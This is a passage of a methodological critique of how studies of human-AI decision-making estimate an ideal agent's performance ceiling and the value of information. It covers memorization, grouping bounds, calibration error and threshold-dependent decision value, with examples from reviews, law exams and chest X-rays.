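Every loss and value in the reanalyses depends on a ceiling that nobody can observe, the performance of an ideal agent. By definition, this agent knows exactly how signals and outcomes are related, but researchers have to estimate that relationship from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded judgments. When the signals are whole reviews or videos, the simplest estimation method greatly overstates how well the agent can perform.

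### An agent that has memorized the answers

The simplest way to estimate how likely a review is to be fake is to find every recorded review with the same text and calculate the share that are fake. But if each text occurs only once, that share is always 0 or 1. An agent fitted this way overfits the data, meaning that it classifies every recorded review correctly but has no basis for judging a new one.

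In the 2024 framework, the agent can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's, so even an agent that has memorized everything doesn't reach a perfect score. Such an agent submits the right answer whenever either one is right, which is the same as Riedl and Weidmann's "oracle selection."

The earlier example with colored flags shows how this distorts the losses. There, an ideal agent that sees both answers and the flag scores 0.833. Suppose the researchers also record a unique text for each case, and that nothing in the texts except the flag indicates who is right. An agent fitted to these records scores 0.94. The table gives the losses, in points of accuracy, for a person who follows the AI in a random 60% of disagreements and for one who uses the flag perfectly.

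| | With the true ceiling (0.833) | With the memorized ceiling (0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice: reliance loss | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Random choice: discrimination loss | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Perfect use of the flag: reliance loss | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Perfect use of the flag: discrimination loss | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Nobody could do better than the person who uses the flag perfectly. Measured against the memorized ceiling, however, this person appears to lose two thirds of the available gain by following the AI on the wrong cases. The reliance loss hardly changes, because the two agents follow the AI about equally often. Overfitting can therefore produce a small reliance loss and a large discrimination loss, the pattern that the 2024 reanalysis found on the law-exam questions.

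### An upper and a lower bound

Guo and colleagues (2024) were aware of this problem and estimated each ceiling in two ways. Their upper bound, used for all the main figures, is the score of the agent fitted to the raw data. For the lower bound, they sorted similar cases into groups with the k-means algorithm and showed the agent only the group. This gives a lower bound because an agent that saw the full case could ignore everything but the group and score at least as well. Using more groups raises the agent's score but leaves fewer cases in each, which makes memorization possible again. They fitted the agent to part of the data, tested it on the rest, and chose a number of groups that balanced a high score against a small gap between the scores on the two parts.

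The more cautious bound depends on the claim. Researchers should use the upper bound to show that there was little room for improvement, as with the hotel reviews, and the lower bound to show that there was a lot, as with the law-exam questions.

Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with the lower bound in their Appendix C and report that all their conclusions hold. The law-exam questions still leave considerable room for improvement, and discrimination loss is still the main source of loss, although Guo and colleagues now call the reliance loss "modest" instead of very minor. For the hotel reviews, the ceiling is still only slightly above the AI's own accuracy. The exception is re-arrest, where, as noted earlier, the two analyses favor opposite groups.

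The check on the law-exam questions shows whether the agent would succeed with new participants, but not whether it would succeed with new questions. Guo and colleagues describe splitting the experiment's data at random, and each row of the data is one person's answer to one question. Because there were only 20 questions, the same ones would appear in both parts. An agent that had memorized that the AI gets question 7 wrong would do just as well on the test part. The error bars have the same limitation, because they come from repeatedly resampling the same trials.

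### A limit on the gap

For the 2025 framework, Guo, Ustun and Hullman turned the grouping into a fixed procedure:

1. Split the data at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Group similar explanations. Then, within each combination of explanation group and predicted label, group similar cases.
3. Use the training half to estimate how common each outcome is in each group of cases, and score the agent on both halves.
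4. Repeat this for many different numbers of groups. Discard every version in which the training score exceeds the test score by 0.01 or more, and keep the one with the highest overall score.

The nesting in the second step ensures that a case's group determines its prediction and explanation group. Otherwise the agent might learn something from the explanation that was lost when the cases were grouped, and Proposition 1 would fail.

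The limit of 0.01 is smaller than the noise. If the agent is right on about 87% of 320 hotel reviews, chance alone makes the scores on the two halves differ by around 0.04. The procedure tries many groupings and keeps the best one that passes, so it favors groupings that pass by luck.

The near-perfect ceiling for the hotel reviews suggests that some memorization remained. Sorting reviews into at most 100 groups is unlikely to beat Lai and Tan's trained classifier by so much on reviews the agent hasn't seen. One possible reason is that each review appears several times in the data, once for each person who judged it, and so ended up in both halves. This could also have happened with the product reviews, where the search also went up to 100 groups although each set contained only 50 reviews.

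### Participants who saw the original cases

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also warn that if the ceiling is estimated from grouped cases, people in the user study should see the groups too, for example as a composite image made by superimposing similar X-rays. Otherwise the ceiling may not be an upper limit on their scores. If a group contains three genuine reviews and one fake, an agent that knows only the group answers "genuine" each time and scores 0.75, but a person who reads the four reviews could get all of them right.

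Even a composite image wouldn't be enough if the AI had made its prediction from the original, because the prediction could reflect details that the composite had lost. People could then use the prediction to beat an agent that saw only the composite.

Participants in all the re-scored experiments saw the originals, so a ceiling based on groups is at best a cautious estimate of what they could have achieved. This barely weakens the claim that people left information unused, because if they fell short of a ceiling that was too low, they also fell short of the true one. But it does affect percentages of the available value. Grouping lowers the estimated ceiling and leftover memorization raises it, and readers can't tell from the published figure which effect is larger.

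### Using a predictive model instead

Guo and colleagues use another method in their paper on the value of information. They train a model to predict the outcome from the signals, let the agent take the best action given the model's probabilities, and score those actions against what actually happened. They prove that the resulting estimate can fall short by at most

$$2\,(M_2-M_1)\times \text{ECE}$$

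where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the lowest and highest possible scores. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. If disease is present in 80% of the cases to which the model gives a 70% probability, the gap for those cases is ten points.

The shortfall in this theorem is only what the agent would gain if researchers corrected its decisions afterwards, for instance by replacing every "70%" with "80%". It excludes any gain from information that the model failed to extract. For example, a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated, so the bound is zero, but the estimated value is also zero, however much an X-ray reveals. The bound is also one-sided, so an estimate can be too high if the baseline, the agent without the signal, is badly calibrated.

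Guo and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays from a Boston teaching hospital. The state is whether the patient has cardiac dysfunction, as judged by two blood tests, and the score is one minus the squared error. They estimated the value of the X-ray image with three kinds of model:

| Model | Average score | Calibration error | Bound on the shortfall | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
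| Linear regression | 0.834 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.086 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.841 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.108 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.076 |

The largest estimate is over 40% higher than the smallest, and for two of the three models the bound is nearly as large as the estimate. Guo and colleagues take the results as support for their theorem because the best-calibrated model gives the highest value. But three models is a very small sample, and nobody knows the true value.

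The columns are also inconsistent with each other. The value of the image should be the average score minus the no-information baseline, which is the same for all three models. The neural network has the highest score, so it should also have the highest value, but it has the lowest. Subtracting each value from its score gives baselines of 0.748, 0.733 and 0.777, but the baseline can't be below 0.75 under this scoring rule. Perhaps the values and the scores come from different parts of the data. If the scores are right, the three values should differ by only about 0.02.

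### Information that the data set lacks

A ceiling can also be too low because people know things that nobody recorded. Giving their answers to the ideal agent corrects this only for knowledge that affects the answers. If a doctor notices something about a patient but doesn't act on it, the data won't show what the doctor noticed, and a yes-or-no answer reveals little about the reasons behind it.

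In the chest X-ray data, radiologists' reports added information to the predictions of all five image models that Guo and colleagues compared. The radiologists may have known something about the patients that the images didn't show, or the models may have missed something in the images, but the data are not enough to tell which. Each model also provided at least 20% of the total available value on top of the reports. The "human decisions" are indirect, because a program derived them from the written reports by labeling findings as positive, negative or uncertain.

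Grouping makes the test harder to interpret. If people saw the original cases but the agent gets only the groups, people's answers can raise the agent's score just by restoring details that the grouping removed. That gain could be mistaken for private knowledge.

Private knowledge probably matters little in most of the re-scored experiments, because strangers judging a hotel review or an offender's profile had only general knowledge to add. The deepfake videos are an exception, because participants could see much that the seven labels left out.

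### Other ways of scoring the same decisions

A signal that is valuable under one score may be worthless under another. Guo and colleagues therefore compare signals under the whole family of threshold rules described earlier, known as V-shaped scoring rules. For a threshold $\mu$ of up to one half, an agent that believes the probability is $p$ and acts on it expects to score

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{|p-\mu|}{2(1-\mu)}$$

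This is a V when plotted against $p$, with its lowest point at $\mu$, where the agent is indifferent between the two actions. (Thresholds above one half work as mirror images.) The rule is ordinary accuracy when $\mu=\tfrac12$. The best attainable score in any two-state decision problem is a weighted sum of such Vs plus a term that information can't change, so checking every threshold is enough.

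Guo and colleagues ran this test on the X-ray models, in threshold steps of 0.01. At every threshold, VisionTransformer added the most to the radiologists' reports and Inception v3 added the least. A hospital could therefore choose between them without first agreeing on how bad a missed diagnosis is. Guo and colleagues didn't report such a test for any of the user studies.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also define a "robust" value of explanation, the lowest value over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Taken literally, this is always zero, because at a threshold of 0 the agent takes the same action whatever it learns. The definition would be useful only with a narrower range of thresholds, such as those doctors might apply.

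### Information that never changes the decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, examine how a person can know more than a model without being worth consulting. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of disease, and a radiologist's opinion is equally likely to move this to 15% or 45%. If the score is accuracy, "healthy" is the best answer with or without the opinion, so the opinion is worth nothing. Under the Brier score it is worth 0.0225. If correctly treating a sick patient earns five points and correctly clearing a healthy one earns one, the doctor should treat whenever the probability is above one sixth. A drop to 15% would change that decision, so the opinion is worth 0.05 points.

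The missing quantity, which they call boundary regret, is what the decision-maker would lose by sticking with the model's best action after hearing the person's opinion. They give a computer-checked proof that the value of consulting the person equals the expected boundary regret. The updated probabilities average to the original probability, so an action that never changes has the same expected score with or without the opinion. Any gain must come from cases where the opinion changes the best action.

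In one of their simulations, the person's signal greatly improved predictions but had zero decision value in every case, because a safe action was always best. The signal improved the log-loss, a measure of how good the probabilities are, by 0.595, compared with 0.408 in the simulation where consulting the person was worthwhile.

They then paired a chest X-ray model with five radiologists on five conditions, using 500 images and taking the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth. Across these 25 pairs, they measured how closely a radiologist's contribution to prediction tracked the estimated decision value:

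| Reward | Treat above | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All right answers count equally | 1/2 | +0.48 |
| Correct positives count five times | 1/6 | −0.05 |
| Correct negatives count five times | 5/6 | −0.11 (7 pairs) |

With the highest threshold, the other 18 pairs had no decision value. Even among the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, 97% had none. The images, model and radiologists were the same throughout. The reward also determined which cases a person should review. When Shah and colleagues ranked cases under the first and second rewards, the top 20% of the two lists had no cases in common.

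Guo and colleagues measure the value of information in units of the task's score, so Shah and colleagues' description of the measure as being about predictive information isn't quite accurate. When the score is accuracy, information that never changes an answer already has zero value. Shah and colleagues' objection does apply where the Brier score is used, as for the deepfakes, because any improvement in the probabilities improves that score. A moderator who removes only videos that are at least 95% likely to be fake might gain nothing from most of the information in the reported shares.

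Errors in the estimated probabilities can also make decision value appear where there is none. In the simulation with the safe action, Shah and colleagues multiplied or divided the odds after the person's opinion by about 2.7. Between 23% and 40% of the cases then appeared to have decision value. They note that better calibration on average doesn't guarantee fewer such errors near a threshold.

### Which findings depend most on these choices

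The findings below run from the most to the least dependent on how the ceiling was estimated and scored.

1. The difference in reliance loss between the two re-arrest groups. Its direction appears to change with the estimate of the ceiling, and the division by a very small available gain magnifies any error.
2. The shares of information in the hotel-review explanations. They rest on a ceiling that looks too high. If the true ceiling were close to the classifier's 0.87, the total value would be about 0.37, not 0.5.
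3. The size of the discrimination loss on the law-exam questions. With only 20 questions, the data can't show how much of it anyone could have avoided. It is safer to conclude that following the AI too often cost people little, since that hardly depends on the ceiling.
4. The information shares for deepfakes. The percentages depend on the seven labels and on the Brier score, but the ratio between the model's 65% and people's 15% doesn't depend on the ceiling, since both have the same denominator.
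5. The near-zero value of most product-review explanations to people who had already seen the AI's prediction. Memorization would have made the explanations look more useful, not less, so it can't explain this result. It could still change under a score other than accuracy.
6. The lack of room for improvement over the AI on hotel reviews. This already rests on the highest ceiling that choosing between the person and the AI allows, so a better estimate could only strengthen it.
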